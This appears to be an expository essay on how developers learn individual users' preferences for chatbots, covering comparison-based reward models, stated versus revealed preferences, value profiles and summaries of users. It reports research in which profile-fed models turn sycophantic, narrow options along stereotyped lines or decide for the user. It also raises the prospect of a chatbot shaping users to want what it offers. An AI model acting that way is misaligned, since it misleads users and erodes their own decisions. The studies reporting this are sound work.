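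More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Flanigan and Si prove that when the evidence from a priority cancels in this way in every case, the same choices are compatible with any weight on that priority from zero to just under one. The volunteer's choices might be noisier if fairness had a larger weight, because her fondness for North would have a smaller one, but a developer would attribute the noise to a low choice steepness.

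A preference for an uneven split does show up in comparisons, but the result may be misleading. Suppose the volunteer wants North to get 55% of deliveries and South 45%, and her dissatisfaction is the sum of the squared gaps between the actual and desired shares. If Tuesday's delivery goes to South, sending Monday's to North reduces her dissatisfaction by 0.60. If Tuesday's goes to North, sending Monday's to South reduces it by 0.40. Averaged over the two cases, North is the better choice, so she picks it for both days. A rule based on her choices would therefore send every delivery to North, although she wants it to get only 55%.

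Someone who uses a chatbot for advice might want it to challenge them about one time in five. In any single comparison, they may well pick the agreeable answer, because the challenge can come another time. If they always do, a chatbot trained with a personal reward model fitted to their choices would never challenge them.

The failure comes from asking about each case separately. If the developer tells the volunteer that Monday's delivery went to North and then asks about Tuesday's, she'll say South. The developer could also ask her to compare whole schedules. Both remedies work well for two deliveries but are much harder to apply to a chatbot, because nobody can read two complete records of its conduct and say which is better.

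### What a forced answer reveals

If someone is undecided and the form requires an answer, something other than their ranking has to settle it. Flanigan and Si simulated how much this misleads a developer. Forty simulated people each had different weights on five features of candidates for some benefit, and a learning program chose which pairs to ask them about. The program assumed that every answer followed the Bradley–Terry model. The simulated people did follow it when they had a clear preference, but settled the other cases in one of three ways. The table shows how much worse the resulting decisions were by the person's own weights, as a share of the available range between the best and worst options:

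| When undecided, the person | Average loss | Largest loss on a single decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows their most important priority that gives a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The forced answers did little harm on typical decisions, and a developer who wants only decent average performance can probably accept them. Rare decisions, however, could go badly wrong. The estimated weights were also off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. For people who fell back on one priority, the program exaggerated that priority in 38 of 40 runs. These errors matter if anyone reads the weights as an account of what a person values.

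The alternative is to let people say that they are undecided. An abstain option reveals the undecided share α in a population, and in these simulations it also helped the program to learn one person's weights. With moderately frequent indecision, the results were:

| Treatment of undecided answers | Error in weights after 100 questions (maximum 2) | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
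| The person must choose, and always follows Bradley–Terry | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| The program discards them | 0.34 | 1.8% |
| The program learns from them | 0.014 | 0.03% |

The first row is an ideal case because these people never flip a coin or default to a favourite priority, yet learning from indecision did far better even there. An undecided answer indicates that the two options are close or that little is at stake, which narrows the possible weights more than a single click for A does. Discarding such answers, as Christiano and colleagues did with pairs their annotators couldn't compare, loses this information and can bias the remaining data. Separate buttons for conflict and indifference gave almost no further gain in speed.

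Real people are unlikely to produce gains this large. The simulated people reported indifference without error whenever the evidence fell below a fixed threshold, which makes each report extremely informative. The ideal forced answers did better only at the highest level of indecision tested. Flanigan and Si add that real people might press "undecided" to save effort, and that the benefit may shrink if a program can't choose the questions.

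Their other proposal is to ask people for their priorities directly. A person would describe in words how the system should and shouldn't behave, and a developer would turn each priority into a formula. Comparisons would then be needed only to estimate the weights. The program could also ask for reasons after each choice, add any new priority that came up, and reinterpret the earlier answers. The volunteer would say that neither shelter should go without. That would give the developer the right formula, but comparisons of single deliveries still couldn't show how much weight to give it, so some questions would have to be about whole schedules.

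Flanigan and Si haven't tested this procedure on people. It also relies on what people say about themselves, and Wu's findings about annotators are a reason for caution about explanations given after a choice. Priorities stated beforehand may be more reliable, but in PRISM they predicted little about which features led people to give higher ratings. The procedure does let people read a list of their own priorities and object to it.

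### Whether an AI should follow a person's preferences

Even if a developer could learn someone's preferences perfectly, it would be a further claim that an AI system should act on them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the name "preferentist" for a cluster of four views:

- People act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility.
- An AI system serves one person well by satisfying that person's preferences.
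- An AI system serves many people well by satisfying their combined preferences.

They argue against all four, and they begin their case against the third with how people form preferences. A preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the reasons, which people use to judge new options. On their account, a person first judges the options by separate values such as honesty or beauty, then weighs those judgements against each other where possible, and then decides. A system that learned the final ordering without the values would have to guess how to extend it to new cases, and could guess in ways the person would reject.

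Preferences also change. When someone's preferences change because they learn a relevant fact, a system can aim at what they would want if they were better informed. But preferences can also drift, or change as people take up new ways of life or adapt to bad circumstances by no longer wanting what they can't have. In those cases neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed, and the preferences alone don't determine which to follow. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that AI systems help change people's preferences. If satisfying preferences is the only test, a chatbot can score as well by gradually teaching its user to want what it offers as by serving what the user already wants.

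Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit when it is uncertain about what the user wants, and it would inform the user about hard choices but leave the decision to them. It would put the user's deeper values ahead of a passing request, let those values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others. It would still have to learn each user's preferences, but only as one input in working out how to help them well.

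They argue that RLHF already works more like this than its usual description suggests. When an annotator judges whether an answer follows the instructions, the comparison is evidence about a standard for following instructions rather than a report of a personal wish. This account fits InstructGPT, whose annotators had to infer what somebody else wanted, better than it fits personal reward models, which are meant to learn what the user likes.

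The best defence of preferences is that adults are entitled to run their own lives, not that preferences measure what is good for them. A patient can refuse a treatment that every doctor recommends, and the refusal counts because it is the patient's decision. Similarly, a user who wants the blunt letter should get it, even if a panel of experts on friendship would choose the warm one. Most of the problems above don't defeat this defence, because a decision can be hard, recent, or different from last week's and still be the person's own.

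It also exposes a weakness in the good-assistant proposal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards for each kind of AI system, so other people would have a say in how a user's own assistant treats that user. Suppose a user understands that a co-signer may have to repay the whole debt and tells the chatbot to stop repeating the warning. Respect for the user's judgement implies that it should stop, but the negotiated standards might not allow it to, depending on what the negotiators thought about warnings.

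Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that their ideal includes respect for autonomy, and that professions already combine autonomy with agreed standards, since a client chooses the aim and the profession limits the means. The two positions then nearly agree on requests that affect only the user, except when an informed user wants something that the agreed standard forbids for the user's own good.

However, respecting a person's judgement means giving authority to what they decide, and a reward model's score is only a prediction of that, based on their choices about other answers. Acting on the prediction saves time when choosing the tone of a letter, and the user can easily ask for another draft. But if a chatbot acted on its prediction of whether the user would co-sign the loan, it would take the decision away from them, even if the prediction was right. The defence also assumes that the judgement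 is the user's own, which becomes doubtful if the chatbot has spent a year shaping it.

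## Comparisons and written statements of what a person wants

A developer can ask people what they want instead of inferring it from their choices. People describe their wishes in instructions to a chatbot, in questionnaires and interviews, and when they correct a summary of themselves. Economists call a preference that a person reports a stated preference, and one inferred from choices a revealed preference. Flanigan and Si's proposal to ask people for their priorities depends on stated preferences, while a reward model fitted to pairwise comparisons learns only revealed ones.

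People's choices can conflict with what they say they want. In *personalization in practice*, a study of 1,200 people by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, participants said they valued privacy, yet a payment of $0.40 made them twice as likely to share sensitive data from a chatbot's memory. Their choices alone can't show whether they placed little value on privacy, thought one more disclosure would make no difference, or hadn't considered who might see the data.

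### Asking for blunt criticism and choosing gentle answers

Suppose a novelist tells a chatbot to criticise her chapters bluntly. Over the next month, it offers her two critiques of each of 20 chapters, and she picks the gentler one 16 times. A personal reward model fitted to her choices would favour gentle critiques, against her instruction. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | What she wants | How to check |
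|---|---|---|
| The gentle critiques happened to make better points | Good points, put bluntly | Show her the same points in two tones |
| By "blunt" she meant that the main problem should come first | Gentle wording, main problem first | Ask her for an example |
| Blunt critiques sting at first but help her revise | Blunt critiques | Ask her again after she has revised |
| She has found that she dislikes bluntness | Gentle critiques | Show her the count and ask |

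Averaging the instruction and the choices as if they were two noisy measurements of the same thing would give a result that is wrong under all four explanations. Suppose the developer takes her instruction to mean that she would pick a blunt critique 80% of the time, a score difference of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, in favour of bluntness. Her choices imply a difference of 1.39 in favour of gentleness. The average is zero, so tone would not affect the reward model's score, and the chatbot might be blunt or gentle at random.

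Her instruction takes effect at once, and it can include a condition, such as being blunt about the plot but gentle about the chapter on her father's death. It can also describe a pattern over many answers, which comparisons of single answers capture poorly. But it doesn't specify how she would trade one quality against another. "Blunt but not cruel" leaves open how harsh a remark can be if it is the most useful one, and "brief" could mean 50 words or 300. Few people could put numbers on such trade-offs, but they make them whenever they choose between two critiques. She may also recognise a good critique by qualities she has no words for.

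Specific requests also tend to reveal more than general priorities, as they did in PRISM. The novelist's request for bluntness is somewhere in between.

### What knowledge of the user is worth

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) compares two ways of using what a developer knows about a user. The first is to generate several answers and choose the one that suits the user best. This gave a predicted win rate of 65%, compared with 54% when the choice was based on the prompt alone. The second is to state the user's preferences in the prompt, which did about as well.

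If the result holds for real users, acting on known preferences is fairly easy and learning them is harder. However, the study estimated the users' preferences and predicted the win rates. A prompt that states an estimated preference can produce answers that fit the estimate but not the person. The 11-point gain is therefore better evidence of how much accurate knowledge of preferences could help than of what users would notice.

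People judged answers based on their own information in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, and there the benefit mostly disappeared. Participants had ChatGPT draw up a profile of them from their past sessions, edited it and added recent events. A language model then answered questions they had previously asked, once with nine relevant entries from this material and once without. After the researchers had filtered the data for quality, 821 judgements from 87 people remained:

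| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with personal information | Preferred the answer without it | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it only if it clearly improves the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use it where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use it whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Under the middle instruction, participants preferred the answer with personal information 48% of the time when Claude Opus 5 wrote it and 31% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. For each person, the researchers picked the 15 questions on which personal information changed the answer most, so the results don't describe ordinary use.

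The same study used comparisons to learn when people want a model to use their personal information. It fitted a reward model to the 291 clearest preferences, using features such as length, headings, the relevance of the personal information and whether the answer made unjustified assumptions about the user. The reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of choices by people it hadn't been trained on. Always picking the answer without personal information would have been right 55% of the time. The reported figures imply that a stronger baseline, picking the kind of answer (with or without personal information) that people usually preferred from each language model, would have been right about 64% of the time.

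This reward model used the same feature weights for everyone, but it shows how a profile and comparisons can usefully complement each other. The profile supplied facts that no set of comparisons would have revealed, and the comparisons showed that people disliked some ways of using those facts.

### A questionnaire about values

A profile can also describe what a person considers important in life. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 values, such as achievement, security, tradition and care for others. The theory arranges them in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones far apart.

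The questionnaire for these values describes 57 people, and respondents rate how similar each one is to themselves from 1 to 6. The researchers average the ratings for each value and subtract the respondent's overall average, so a positive score means that the value matters more to this person than their other values do on average. The scores rank a person's values but don't show how strongly the person holds them compared with other people.

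Few requests involve all 19 values. A language model therefore labels each value's relevance to the request as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the method multiplies this by the person's score:

$$s_v = u_v \cdot r_v$$

where u_v is the importance of value v to the person and r_v is its relevance. The two values with the highest products guide the answer. Here is how this might work for a user who asks whether to co-sign a friend's loan, with invented scores:

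| Value | Importance to the user | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being dependable to friends | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Independence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Protecting nature | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Personal security | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |

The prompt would include an instruction to favour dependability and independence and to give personal security less weight. Protecting nature is this user's most important value, but it isn't relevant to the loan.

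Poole and Jahanbakhsh had a language model write 1,501 scenarios in which someone asks for advice and two values conflict. From a nationally representative survey of 959 Americans, they chose 152 profiles that were as different from each other as possible. For each profile, they had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answer scenarios that weren't used in training. They tried prompting and two ways of changing the model itself, and collected 20,064 answers per method. One, activation steering, adds a pattern associated with a value to the model's internal activity while it writes. The other uses DPO to train a small set of extra weights for each value on pairs of answers, only one of which expresses the value.

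GPT-4o mini rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. The researchers measured success as the rank correlation between these ratings and the person's profile, counting only values relevant to the scenario. Another AI judge rated the reasoning from 1 to 5.

| Method | Match with the profile | Quality of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Demographic details | 0.13 | 3.95 |
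| All 19 values in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Two selected values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Two selected values and activation steering | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Two selected values and trained weights | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Two well-chosen values worked better than the whole profile, perhaps partly because models treat too many facts about a user as relevant, as Zhang, Liu and August found. Demographic details barely helped, which fits the weak results for demographics on PRISM. The four methods that don't change the model ranked in the same order on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The match was poorest for people who put power or achievement first, possibly because these priorities conflict with the caring and cautious manner models learn in training.

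The measure checks whether an answer expresses a profile's values, and the best methods were told which values to express, so some improvement is unsurprising. The improvement also doesn't show that the people behind the profiles would have preferred the answers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh deliberately avoided asking users, because a user's judgement of fit could also reflect other qualities of the answer. That is a reasonable way to isolate the expression of values, but it doesn't test what matters most to users, which is whether they prefer the answers.

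Human readers noticed a much smaller change. When 51 participants rated answers on a six-point scale, selecting two values raised their apparent strength from 4.44 to 4.62 and left irrelevant values unchanged. The AI ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.48, so they are a rough guide. Comparisons could supply the missing evidence if people who have filled in the questionnaire chose between an answer based on their own profile and one based on somebody else's, without knowing which is which.

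### Turning past choices into words

A developer can also obtain a description without asking for one. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, present PLUS, which trains a language model to summarise a user's past choices or conversations. The reward model then reads the summary, z, before it scores an answer. A summary earns a high reward if it helps the reward model predict another of the user's choices:

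$$\text{reward for } z = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}\mid z)-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}\mid z)\big)$$

Suppose one summary of the novelist lists the chapters she has discussed. This doesn't help predict her next choice, so the reward model gives that choice a probability of 0.5, and the summary gets a reward of log 0.5, or −0.69. Another summary says that she picks critiques that begin with a chapter's strengths. If this raises the probability to 0.8, the reward is −0.22, and reinforcement learning makes summaries like it more likely. Training alternates between the summariser and the reward model, so each adapts to the other. Nam and colleagues found that without this training, even GPT-4's summaries often missed details needed to predict a user's choices.

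PLUS reportedly improved accuracy by 11% to 77% over a shared reward model. The larger figure must be a relative gain, because random guessing is already right half the time. On PRISM, answers that GPT-4o wrote using PLUS's summaries won 72% of comparisons against its default answers. But PLUS barely improved on a shared model in later tests by Wang, Zhao and colleagues. Both teams used simulated users built from UltraFeedback, so the gains seem to depend heavily on the setup.

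Users can also read a summary, an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. The novelist couldn't do anything with a latent vector such as (0.3, −1.2). If a summary described her as preferring gentle criticism, she could add that she wants the main problem first, however gently it is put. Correcting the record through choices would be slow, since she would have to pick the blunt critique at least 12 times in a row just to even the count. *Promptile* (2026), which treats recurring prompting habits as something to save and reuse, draws on arguments from earlier research that people need to see and control how a system adapts to them, however accurate its guesses are.

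People may miss mistakes in a summary even when they read it. PLUS rewards summaries for predicting choices, so "she can't take criticism" might score as well as "she likes encouragement". Many of Wu's annotators defended answers they had rejected, and people might as readily accept a plausible but false account of themselves. A correction helps only if it changes the reward model's predictions, which is uncertain because small networks' predictions often stayed the same when labels in a user's history were reversed. A developer could test this by reversing a statement in the summary and checking whether the predicted choices change.

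### The costs of using a profile

Large models do respond to written preferences, sometimes too much. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave 13 models a profile of the user, past conversations, both or neither. Each profile listed ten attributes, including age, profession, health and preferences. The researchers looked for three problems:

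- Irrelevant personalisation, in which the model brings personal details into an answer that doesn't need them.
- Preference narrowing, in which the model leaves out options that would be useful to the user.
- Sycophantic bias, in which the model takes the user's side when it should correct them or stay neutral.

Averaging the results for the 13 models gives these scores out of 100, where a lower score means a bigger problem:

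| Measure | Neither | Profile | Past conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal details | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Including useful options | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

The profile caused most of the deterioration on all three measures. The fall in the last row is consistent with the increased agreement Bhattacharjee and colleagues found. In another test, Wang, Wu and colleagues reversed the preference in the profile, and 94.8% of answers moved to the opposite side. Correcting a profile is effective when a system follows it this closely, but a mistaken entry will affect the answers just as much.

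To measure narrowing, the researchers combined 100 requests for advice with 50 invented people. For each request, they pooled the options that a model suggested across all 50 people, about 20 in total, and marked which ones would be useful to each person. Models included about 43% of the useful options when they were given a person's profile, compared with 81% when they weren't. Someone may prefer four good suggestions to fifteen, so including fewer isn't necessarily worse. It is more worrying that the omissions varied with attributes such as gender, age and physical health, in ways that reinforced stereotypes. Comparisons wouldn't expose this problem if both answers left out the same option.

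Some problems with personalisation are easy to reduce. Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to consider first whether it needed the personal information raised its score for avoiding irrelevant details from 16 to 91, but raised its share of useful options only from 31% to 39%. These figures come from a stress test that used complete profiles and past conversations designed to provoke these problems. AI judges scored most of the answers, and human annotators agreed with their judgements 84% to 90% of the time. The annotators also rated the answers' usefulness, which didn't fall in proportion to the measured problems. The researchers conclude that the right amount of personalisation depends on the task.

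A stored preference can also have effects the user never asked for. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested 20 questions whose answers depend on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. With a neutral memory, models named one option without explaining the trade-off at most 3% of the time. With a stored preference for short answers, the Gemini model did so in 38% of answers and the DeepSeek model in 33%, though another model stayed at 3%. Someone who asks for short answers probably doesn't expect the chatbot to make the decision for them.

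### Choosing the evidence

Comparisons are better evidence than written statements for qualities such as tone or the right amount of detail, especially when the choices are frequent, the stakes are low and the person will experience the answer much as they did when judging it. They are also the best check on whether people like what a system does with their stated wishes. Many participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* preferred answers that did not use their profiles, even though they had edited those profiles themselves.

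Written statements are better than comparisons for expressing conditions, limits and wishes about a system's conduct over time, and for rare decisions that no past choice resembles. A person who never wants a chatbot to mention an illness should be able to say so instead of having to reject a series of answers that mention it. Statements also deserve more weight when an answer's immediate appeal is a poor guide to its value, as may happen when the answer contains criticism. But a developer should read statements narrowly, since a request for short answers is strong evidence about preferred length and almost no evidence about what the person wants on an unrelated subject, such as insurance.

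In most other cases, it makes sense to use the statement to set the aim and the comparisons to fill in the details. The developer could follow the novelist's instruction by having every critique name the main problem, and use her choices to decide how much praise to include. When her instruction and her choices conflict on something that matters, the developer should show her the pattern and ask what she wants. Once she has seen that she picked the gentler critique 16 times out of 20, her answer will be better informed than her original instruction. Unlike her choices, it will also be a decision about how she wants the chatbot to treat her.

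What a person is asking for now should also take priority over any stored description. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for personalised conversations, found that profiles became less useful as a conversation revealed more about what the user wanted. Users classed as expressive preferred answers based on a profile 62.8% of the time, while those who gave only light responses preferred them 38.1% of the time. If that pattern is general, profiles help least with the people who reveal least about what they want in conversation, and asking them directly may work better than guessing.
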